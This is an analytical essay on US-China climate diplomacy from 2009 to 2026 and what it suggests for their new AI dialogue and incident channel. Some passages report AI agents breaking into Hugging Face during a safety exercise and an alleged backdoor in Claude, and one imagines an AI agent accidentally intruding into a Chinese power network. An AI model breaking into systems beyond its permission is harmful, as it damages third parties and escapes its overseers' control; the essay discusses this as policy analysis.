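Climate talks restarted slowly after Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022 and let their envoys resume contact. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, and relations froze again. Kerry did not visit Beijing until July, after the secretary of state and the treasury secretary had gone. Hong Kong Free Press' *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation, John Kerry says* (2023) reports that he and Xie talked for about four hours on the first day.

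Kerry's visit to Beijing produced no breakthrough. CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China* interpreted the State Department's vague announcement as a sign of how hard it had become to keep other disputes from affecting the climate talks. According to USIP, Xi told a national conference on the environment during the visit that China would cut its emissions on its own timeline, not because other countries wanted it to.

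The envoys met again from 4 to 7 November 2023 at Sunnylands, where Obama and Xi had first met as presidents ten years earlier. Their governments published the resulting statement a week later, on the eve of a summit between Biden and Xi near San Francisco. *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) referred to the presidents' meeting in Bali. Kerry and Xie agreed to start and lead the working group promised in Glasgow, and to begin technical work on methane at once. Each country would try to advance at least five large projects to capture carbon dioxide by 2030. Both countries' targets for 2035 would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, which Seligsohn and Mazzocco say China had never promised before. The statement kept the 2014 wording about "different national circumstances".

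At the summit the next day, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military talks and cooperation against drugs, and to start talks on AI. The climate envoys had been negotiating since July 2023, four months before the military talks returned. USIP had hoped for roughly this sequence when it called climate a possible "steppingstone" to other kinds of cooperation. But the climate talks seem to have depended on the wider relationship, since the presidents had met before the envoys did and two cabinet members had gone to Beijing before Kerry. The military talks remained suspended while only the climate talks had resumed, and they returned at a summit that both presidents wanted to succeed. That shared wish seems to explain the week's agreements.

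Climate cooperation depended only partly on the wider relationship. It ended in 2017, when relations were tolerable, because the American president didn't want it. The two sides still reached two climate agreements in 2021, when relations were poor. Cooperation seems to have needed willing governments in both capitals and relations just good enough that Beijing would not suspend it as a punishment.

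### Rivalry over clean technology

By the 2020s climate had also become harder to separate from other disputes because much of climate policy was now industrial policy. The conflict over solar panels began well before then. Feng notes that since November 2011 the United States had opened two investigations into Chinese subsidies and dumping, which led to much higher tariffs. The disputes therefore ran alongside the 2014–2016 partnership without stopping it. In January 2018 Trump put a new 30% tariff on solar panels from nearly every country.

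Biden wanted much more clean energy than Trump did, but he also wanted Americans to make the equipment. At the briefing where Kerry called climate a standalone issue, Gina McCarthy, who ran domestic climate policy, added to his answer on China that clean energy "has to be manufactured in the United States", not in other countries. But China was ahead in making the equipment, and the Lowy Institute judged that the United States could not decarbonise without Chinese solar equipment. It also saw Washington making climate technology part of its effort to counter China.

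Chinese officials had similar ambitions. They wanted China to dominate the industries making batteries, electric vehicles and wind turbines, and renewable energy would also make the country less dependent on oil shipped through straits that the US Navy could close in a war. A government with these motives will build solar farms whether or not it trusts the United States, and it has a reason to treat American climate policy as a commercial threat.

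In May 2024 Biden raised the extra tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%, on solar cells from 25% to 50%, and on batteries for electric cars from 7.5% to 25%. Such tariffs make it more expensive to cut emissions, at least for a while. Jigar Shah, an American solar advocate, had made that objection to the earlier duties on panels. Supporters could answer that voters would not keep paying for a transition that gave the jobs to China.

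The envoys mostly left this rivalry aside. USIP reports that Kerry's talks in July 2023 covered China's objections to restrictions on solar panels and battery parts, but the Sunnylands statement does not mention tariffs. The approach worked for a time. China's new climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, visited the United States in the same month that Biden raised the tariffs. Wang and Bland's *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation* records that Podesta, who had succeeded Kerry, went to China in September for a meeting of the working group. So the two countries could still keep climate talks separate from a large trade dispute, even one over climate-related goods, two years after they had failed to do so over Taiwan.

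### What kept some cooperation going

Wang and Bland credit personal ties and institutions with sustaining the cooperation, and also stress the work of US states and Chinese provinces and the condition of the wider relationship. The breaks in cooperation between 2017 and 2024 tested all four factors.

| Possible support | After the US exit in 2017 | After the suspension in 2022 | With new envoys in 2024 |
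|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ties | Stern had left; Xie still wanted to cooperate | Kerry and Xie kept in touch, but formal talks stopped | Kerry and Xie had both gone; talks continued |
| Institutions | Washington ended the working group; technical projects faded later | The new group had not begun its work | The new group met |
| States and provinces | California signed new agreements | Absent from China's list of countermeasures | Both governments supported them |
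| Overall relations | Tolerable at first, then much worse | Very bad | Steadier |

Personal ties seem to have mattered less than their reputation suggests. Stern told Bloomberg that Xie was "somebody that I could always trust", and Wang and Bland say that Kerry and Xie stayed in frequent contact through the worst periods. Their contact probably helped them write the Sunnylands statement faster once their presidents allowed it. But it could not get the presidents to agree, and the talks continued in 2024 after both men had left.

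The institutions did little better. Obama's working group ended soon after his presidency, and its successor existed only on paper for two years. A standing group makes it easier for new envoys to take over, as Liu and Podesta did, but either government can close it at any time. Agreed wording has lasted better. The compromise phrase of 2014 survived two changes of US president, and no envoy had to renegotiate it.

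California's links with China lasted best. Brown signed an agreement with China in 2018, and his successor, Gavin Newsom, renewed it with China's environment ministry in April 2022. Lewis told Wallace that such work was "somewhat insulated" from the tensions between the two national governments. Davidson pointed out that California, like China's coastal provinces, imports about a third of its electricity, so officials on both sides could compare practical problems. Newsom visited China in October 2023, where he met Xi and signed five nonbinding agreements, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What California's climate diplomacy with China achieves*.

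This cooperation still involved national politics, however, because it was local only on the American side. Lewis noted that a US state would normally sign with a Chinese province, while California's partner was a ministry in Beijing. China's government could have added California to its list in August 2022, and evidently preferred not to. Newsom's visit also came a few weeks before the presidential summit, when Beijing was improving relations with Americans in general.

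California was not typical. In *Paradiplomacy in Hard Times*, Jaros and Newland (2024) collected data on US states' actions toward China since 2012. State governments expanded their official contacts in the early 2010s, but many states and cities later cut them back and adopted measures against China as friction between the two countries grew. So most local links tended to follow the national relationship, much as the official climate talks did after 2021.

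Researchers had some of the same advantages as California. According to Brookings, American and Soviet scientists kept working together during the Cold War, which gave the two sides people who could talk when their leaders couldn't. A climate institute that Brown founded at Berkeley in 2019 came to coordinate California's work with China. But scientists can't commit their governments to anything, and by 2020 American restrictions had made joint research harder.

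In December 2024, a month after Trump won a second term, Brown, Xie and three scholars published an article in *Nature*. *Subnational work key to Sino-US climate cooperation* (Chang, 2024) reports that they urged states, provinces and cities in both countries to expand their work together. Xie, who had negotiated with the American government for most of the years since 2007, now hoped to make progress through California.

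## AI talks begin and climate leaves the agenda, 2023–2026

At their November 2023 summit near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about another global risk, artificial intelligence. By 2026, the two governments had an AI dialogue with two different names, and the United States had almost completely left climate diplomacy.

### The first AI talks, 2023–2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Washington sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, who handled the relationship as a whole, led the Chinese team. This mismatch probably made it harder to discuss technical questions such as how to test a model. It also suggests that Beijing saw the meeting as part of its general diplomacy with Washington rather than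 as separate technical work. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting for this agreement. The meeting did come first, but the promise was also easy to make. Neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, and there were no inspections, so neither had to rely much on the other. The talks then lapsed, and the next formal exchange came 28 months after Geneva.

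### From the Beijing summit to the September agreement

When Xi met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he again suggested working together on AI, along with infectious diseases, illegal immigration, telecom fraud and money laundering, according to Fortune (2025). The report does not list climate among his suggestions.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results. The White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes 200 Boeing aircraft and more than 400 beef facilities but does not mention AI.

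The two sides may have wanted to discuss different things. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. But before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. On 21 July, Reuters was still reporting that a dialogue was planned, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was taking the lead in AI.

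The first exchange took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held it during their eighth round of trade talks. Diplomats and security officials had handled AI in Geneva. AI was now part of the same talks as tariffs, so a breakdown in those talks could leave the AI dialogue without a venue.

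Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. The two lists match almost word for word on AI. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The dialogue is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American list, with its next exchange due "by November", and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese list, with the exchange due "in November".

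The White House also said that the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list does not include this. Researchers usually reserve that term for AI far more capable than people. Trump uses it for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, so "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" probably refer to the same systems here.

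Neither text defines an incident. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, during a safety exercise, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such a case, where the known victim was American. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more warnings than Chan's.

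The channel also needs measures that the two presidents did not announce. A government can't warn another about an accident that a company hasn't reported, so Triolo thought both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel. The 2015 cyber agreement was more specific, because it obliged each side to answer requests for help and it set a schedule of meetings.

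### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, which went well beyond his aim in May of keeping models from non-state actors. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

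Six days later the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The US already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, but they could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rules target such rentals, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

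Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times (2026). China responded to the chip rules by threatening trade measures but kept talking about AI safety, much as it had suspended only the cyber talks after the American hacking charges of 2014. This suggests that Beijing was willing to keep the chip dispute separate from AI safety, at least in the few days before and during a summit it was hosting.

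The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached a more definite agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement contains this agreement. China's foreign ministry did not mention military systems in its account, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

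Even in Bessent's version, the promise is hard to interpret. "Any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions", and armies already use AI to pick out objects in drone footage and rank threats. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The November 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was narrower but clearer, because a launch is a single decision that very few people can make.

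| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of AI in the fact sheet; Bessent speaks of "AI protocols" and non-state actors | An intergovernmental AI dialogue, with no agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November, and an incident channel |
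| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | AI under human control, with no mention of military systems |

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. VOA had expected talks around the time of the APEC summit. The Chinese account, Bessent's interview and the news reports from Shenzhen describe what the presidents discussed but mention no separate session for officials. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting. If that is right, the two governments kept to their timetable, but the conversation also had to cover trade, Taiwan and drugs. By late November the two governments had not said that the incident channel was working. The presidents expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

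Trump's remarks leave some doubt about how much he wants from the dialogue. After the summit he said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But in Shenzhen he had called AI "almost completely good", and he has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it.

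### The American exit from climate diplomacy

While AI was returning to the agenda, Washington was leaving the institutions that Obama and Xi had worked through. The second US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. By joining quickly in 2016, the two countries had gained the protection of a waiting period that kept the United States in the agreement until November 2020, but that period had long since ended and could not delay the second exit.

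Washington's notice of 27 February 2026 goes further, because it applies to the 1992 UN climate convention itself. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Biden returned to the agreement within a month of taking office, but after February 2027 a president who wanted to do so would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would need a new Senate vote.

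Until then the United States remains a member of the convention and can take part in its yearly conferences. It chose not to attend the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, or the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey. Berwyn (2026), in *UN’s COP31 Climate Conference Fizzles Out as Global Policy Divides Deepen*, reported that the Antalya talks ended on 22 November without agreement on climate finance, fossil fuels or carbon capture. Governments also failed to adopt a cover decision, the general political text that usually sums up a conference's agreements.

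The United States and China settled some of their differences before the Paris conference, which made it easier for other countries to agree. Nobody did this before Antalya, but the missing partnership does not fully explain the result. The Copenhagen talks nearly collapsed even though Obama and Wen Jiabao both attended, and the disputes in Antalya involved many other governments.

### Climate, health and nuclear weapons in the summit documents

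The official results of the three 2026 meetings contain very little about other global risks. The White House's May fact sheet has no item on climate, health or biosecurity. It mentions bird flu only because China agreed to resume poultry imports from American states free of the disease. Its nuclear items concern Iran and North Korea, not American or Chinese weapons.

Xinhua's September list has no climate or health item either. The announced result most closely related to climate was a coal sale. China will import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028, according to the White House text printed in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China burns more than 4 billion tonnes a year, so 10 million tonnes would be at most about a quarter of one per cent of its use. The sale may replace coal from elsewhere and add nothing to emissions, but Obama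 and Xi probably would not have announced it.

Earlier documents covered health, including one from Trump's first term. The White House's *President Obama’s Visit to China* (2014) began its list of agreements with global and regional challenges, and thanked China for its help against Ebola. After Trump's visit to Beijing in 2017, the White House reported a promise to share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Trump's general dislike of such subjects therefore can't fully explain the narrower agenda of 2026. Beijing does not seem to have insisted on climate, although just before the May summit the Communist Party's main newspaper named climate change and AI safety as shared challenges.

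Nuclear weapons did come up in November, when Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a summit in Shenzhen. In a joint declaration, they repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February, and the leaders set no format or deadline for the new dialogue, as Hilotin (2026) noted in *'No winners in nuclear war'*. The rest of the declaration dealt with UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts, according to Croucher (2026) in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

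This nuclear dialogue and the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries agreed in September to conclude "as soon as possible" both came soon after the first AI exchange. As with the agreements of 2014, a shared summit explains the timing well enough without spillover from the AI talks. Trump has wanted three-way nuclear arms talks since his first term, and China still refuses them because its arsenal is much smaller. The military memorandum came out of the same summit as the incident channel, and Xi had used his visit to ask for regular military dialogue.

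### How relations steadied without climate

In September 2016 the two governments called climate "a central pillar" of their relationship. In 2026 Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and expected to meet again in December. So the two countries can evidently have fairly steady relations without cooperating on climate, though none of the three summits settled a major dispute. The 2026 meetings are weaker evidence about 2014–2016, when climate cooperation might have helped steady relations, as other things did in 2026.

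In October 2025, after months of rising tariffs and restrictions, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's commitments, which included stopping the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lifting controls on rare earth exports and ending retaliation against American chip companies. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they later extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

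The truce does not require much trust, because each government learned in 2025 that the other could do it serious harm, and each can inflict it again if the other cheats. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that new Chinese controls on rare earths would "blow up" the truce, and advised Beijing not to impose them in response to the chip rules. Chinese commentators had once hoped climate would be a "new anchor" for the relationship, but in November 2026 He Weiwen, a Chinese trade specialist, gave that role to trade.

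In May the two governments also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade is supposed to ease tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. It first met by video on 13 November, but the first reports from Shenzhen gave no starting date for the cuts. Cooperation against drugs had produced more. In August China arrested 21 people over fentanyl ingredients, using information from American police.

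Both presidents also relied heavily on their personal relationship. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the promise of further meetings as perhaps the biggest result of the September summit. These ties may not last long, since Trump has two years left in office. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, did not expect summits to change American policy on competition with China.

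Trump's restraint over Taiwan may also have contributed to the calm. Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026) reported that after his May visit he held back an arms package for the island worth about $14 billion and called it a "very good negotiating chip". Critics had accused Obama of going easy on China at sea to protect a climate deal, but they never had much evidence that this was his motive. In 2026 Trump himself stated the link between the arms package and negotiations with China, which did not involve climate.

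## What the climate record implies for AI talks

The hopes for the AI talks resemble those American think tanks had for climate in 2009. Some of the differences between AI and climate would help trust spread, while others would hinder it.

### What people expect of the talks

China's foreign ministry has drawn the most direct link between the AI talks and the wider relationship. Three days after the September 2026 summit, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that exchanges with Washington on AI were also part of building "strategic stability" between the two countries, Xinhua reported.

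Scholars who hope AI talks will build trust mostly expect that trust to help with AI itself. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that she expected no breakthrough in November, but even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University proposed starting with emergency contact points between government agencies, which might later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. The climate record gives this narrower hope some support, since the agreement on HFCs encouraged the White House to try for joint targets. George Chen, a consultant, thinks trust may have to come from outside AI. He told Ng that the two countries might begin with something easy, such as farm trade, because AI and chip controls were more contentious.

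Others want only a minimal arrangement that can survive the rivalry. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tension is high, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts from both governments to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each side would adopt safety measures because it thought them wise, not in exchange for something from the other side.

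They see the 2024 promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches as a model, because the two governments negotiated when and where to announce it but not whether to follow it. Xie Zhenhua described the 2014 climate targets similarly. Triolo would also like the two governments to define red lines on cyber operations and biosecurity, but MacCarthy and Schonander think he hopes for too much too soon.

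American and Chinese supporters of a minimum arrangement disagree about what it should leave out. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls out of the talks. China Daily complained in an editorial of 12 November that Washington called for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Kerry and Wang Yi had the same disagreement over climate in 2021.

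Some people expect rivalry to leave the talks with little content. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could build some confidence, and that tighter chip controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, says American critics also worry that both governments may want to talk without acting, because talks give a summit another result to list, make each side look responsible and delay binding rules.

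The Geneva meeting of 2024 partly supported the pessimists' view. After Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives the talks could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances". In Geneva the discussion drifted into politics and trade. But the roadmap had also suggested that an agreement on human control of nuclear launches could be an early success, and the two presidents reached one six months after Geneva.

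### What two studies found about common ground

Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel published a survey of thirteen people in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track 2 talks, in which scholars and former officials meet without authority to negotiate. The respondents rated twelve possible topics for official AI talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility, the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress on the topic, and on value, the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

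The former officials and the Track 2 group both broadly thought the topics were valuable. But the former officials gave only two of the twelve a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the ratings for value and chance of progress, nuclear risk ranked near the top, along with AI help with chemical, biological and other weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger from non-state actors.

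Thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and referrals can't represent either profession. The gap between the groups is still plausible, because the officials had seen talks fail, while people who give their time to unofficial talks presumably think that talking works. Experience can also make officials too pessimistic. Stern doubted in January 2014 that China would announce climate targets alongside the United States, but it did so that November. The survey was about progress on AI, so even the optimists were not predicting that such progress would help with other issues.

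Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024. These included laws, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or type of regulation it discussed. They then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Overlap was strong on transparency, for example, because both countries wanted users to have more information about AI systems and their outputs.

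The researchers left out international declarations, so diplomatic politeness alone doesn't explain the overlap. But about two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the team did not formally measure how consistently its members applied the labels. One of the main American sources was Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked within hours of taking office.

Shared wording is weak evidence of agreement. The United States and China both accepted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in 1992 and then argued for two decades about what it required. Something similar could happen with AI. Kimmel points out that when Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

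### Where AI differs from climate

Six features affect whether trust from AI talks could carry over to other disputes more easily than trust from the climate talks did:

| Feature | Climate, 2014–2016 | AI, 2026 | Carry-over compared with climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to rivalry | Far from military disputes, with some trade conflict over solar panels | Central to military and economic competition | Less likely |
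| Gains from acting alone | Cleaner air and less dependence on imported fuel | Safer models at home, but limits on development could cost a country its lead | About the same for testing, less likely for limits |
| Visible compliance | Others can estimate emissions, though slowly | Companies and armies can hide most of it | Less likely |
| Negotiators | Specialist climate envoys | The officials who lead the trade talks | More likely |
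| Domestic support | Mostly from one American party | Some under presidents of both parties | No more likely, but the talks may last longer |
| Dependence on leaders | High | High | About the same |

Because AI is so closely tied to the rivalry, ordinary competition keeps producing new reasons for distrust. Xiao gives several examples from 2026. Bessent raised the idea of sanctions on Chinese AI companies during an argument over whether they had copied the abilities of American models. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using it. Climate negotiators faced nothing like this in 2015. But trust would also be worth more in AI, if the two sides could build it. Officials who learned to believe each other about break-ins by AI agents would already have made progress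 on hacking, a dispute that the climate partnership did little to ease.

On some AI issues, each country gains by acting alone. A country that tests its models before release mainly protects its own power grid, much as a country that burns less coal cleans its own air. Both countries can therefore act in parallel, but because neither has to rely on the other, talks on these issues create little trust. A country that alone accepted limits on how powerful its AI systems may become could fall behind. A deal on such limits would therefore need trust and, if both sides kept to it, would probably create more.

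Kimmel describes one proposal for such a deal, called Plan A, in which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel doubts that China would accept, because it might see the plan as a covert way to contain its rise. China also seems to prefer catching up in nuclear weapons to negotiating from behind, and may take the same view of AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

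Trust also grows more slowly when neither side can see whether the other is keeping its word. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor November's understanding on military AI, as TechRadar notes. Observers can't tell from a distance whether a human approved a strike. Similarly, if six months pass without a warning from Washington through the incident channel, Beijing can't tell whether American companies had no serious accidents or Washington kept quiet about one. But if an accident later became public and Washington had already warned Beijing about it, that warning would be better evidence of good faith than any summit statement.

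The choice of negotiators makes AI talks more likely than the climate talks to improve cooperation on other issues. Stern and Xie, the climate negotiators, had no authority over tariffs or naval patrols. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng jointly led the first AI dialogue in September, and they also lead the trade talks, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through the same trade channel. If Bessent came to trust He on AI, he could act on that trust in the tariff talks.

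But the two men had been bargaining over trade before they discussed AI, so it would be hard to tell which subject had produced the trust. Neither man is an AI specialist. Companies and universities have much of the knowledge while governments have the power to decide, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap".

Domestic politics may help the AI talks to last. Biden started them and Trump restarted them, so unlike the climate partnership, they have already outlived a change of party in the White House. However, much of the American support depends on keeping chips out of the talks. McGuire can favour both tighter chip controls and safety talks because he regards them as separate. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Democrats are signalling a push for stricter chip controls in the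 new Congress, which takes office in January 2027. Politicians who accept the talks only if they affect nothing else would resist any sign of spillover.

Public opinion would also now make it harder for any president to defend relying on Beijing's word. In May 2024, 81% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China, according to CSIS, compared with 55% in Pew's survey of spring 2016.

Both sets of talks depended heavily on the two presidents. Chan thinks Trump is more willing to allow the discussions because he is confident that the United States is ahead in AI. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could end his interest just when the talks mattered most. Neither Trump's confidence nor Xi's wish for calm requires much trust. Xi's reasons for wanting calm include a party congress in 2027 at which observers expect him to win a fourth term, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on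 US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

The difficulty of seeing whether each side complies probably matters most. Well-placed negotiators can spread trust only if they first have reason to trust each other, and the AI agreements made so far give them few chances to learn whether the other side is reliable.

### Whether research ties are more durable

Unofficial ties might make up for weak official ones. In the China Focus prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li argues that joint research on AI governance grew stronger while official cooperation broke down, and that it survived a political freeze that climate channels could not.

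His best example is a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that began in October 2019. The participants held twelve rounds through the pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. They also wrote a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. In another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading scientists from both countries have met five times since October 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval.

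Li gives three reasons for this durability. First, both countries face the same technical risks. Second, AI has no established scientific body like the UN's climate panel, so researchers have more to do together. Third, many of the researchers know each other from earlier jobs.

But Li compares AI researchers with climate diplomats. Most of the difference between the fields disappears when one compares researchers with researchers and diplomats with diplomats. In both fields, official talks stopped for long periods, and private ties outlasted them. Some climate work outside the official talks also continued, such as California's agreements with China. In March 2024, CSIS and Brookings brought American and Chinese experts to Bellagio, Italy, for four days of Track 2 talks on farming and climate change.

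Funding may explain some of this. Two private foundations pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. The Clean Energy Research Center was vulnerable to such cuts.

The AI ties may also be weaker than Li suggests. Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, writes that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly have become "increasingly limited". CSIS reports that many Track 2 meetings on all subjects have moved online or to other countries because Chinese experts fear questioning at the American border and Americans fear detention in China.

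A dialogue can also last for years without influencing anyone in power. Li admits that the most substantive cooperation happens where it has the least direct effect on policy, and that there is no procedure for adding the glossary's definitions to American technical standards. Ryan Hass, Obama's former China director, and Colin Kahl were more hopeful about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in their 2024 article, *Laying the Groundwork for US-China AI Dialogue*.

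The official talks seem to have resumed in 2026 mainly in response to a new AI model. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and would not be released publicly. This was a shock like the Ebola epidemic or North Korea's nuclear test, which brought the two governments together regardless of how much they trusted each other. The years of unofficial talks may still have helped officials decide what to discuss.

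### If a chip dispute stopped the talks

The five explanations of the climate record lead to different expectations of what would happen if the AI talks broke down. Suppose that in January 2027, just before the trade truce expires, Washington starts to enforce its new limits on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. Enforcement could hurt China, because one Washington think tank had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times. Beijing responds by suspending the AI dialogue, although the incident channel is working by then. A month later, an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into the network of a Chinese power company.

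Sisson thinks messages about infrastructure this critical should quickly reach both leaders, but one side would have to send the message and the other would have to believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

If the AI dialogue ended, any discussions within it of AI help with biological weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command would end too, regardless of trust. Work outside the dialogue is a better test of whether trust had spread. Examples are the nuclear risk dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen and, if the two countries had one by then, an exchange of flu samples between health agencies. Climate would be a weak test, because Washington has already left climate diplomacy and few official climate talks remain to be cut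 off.

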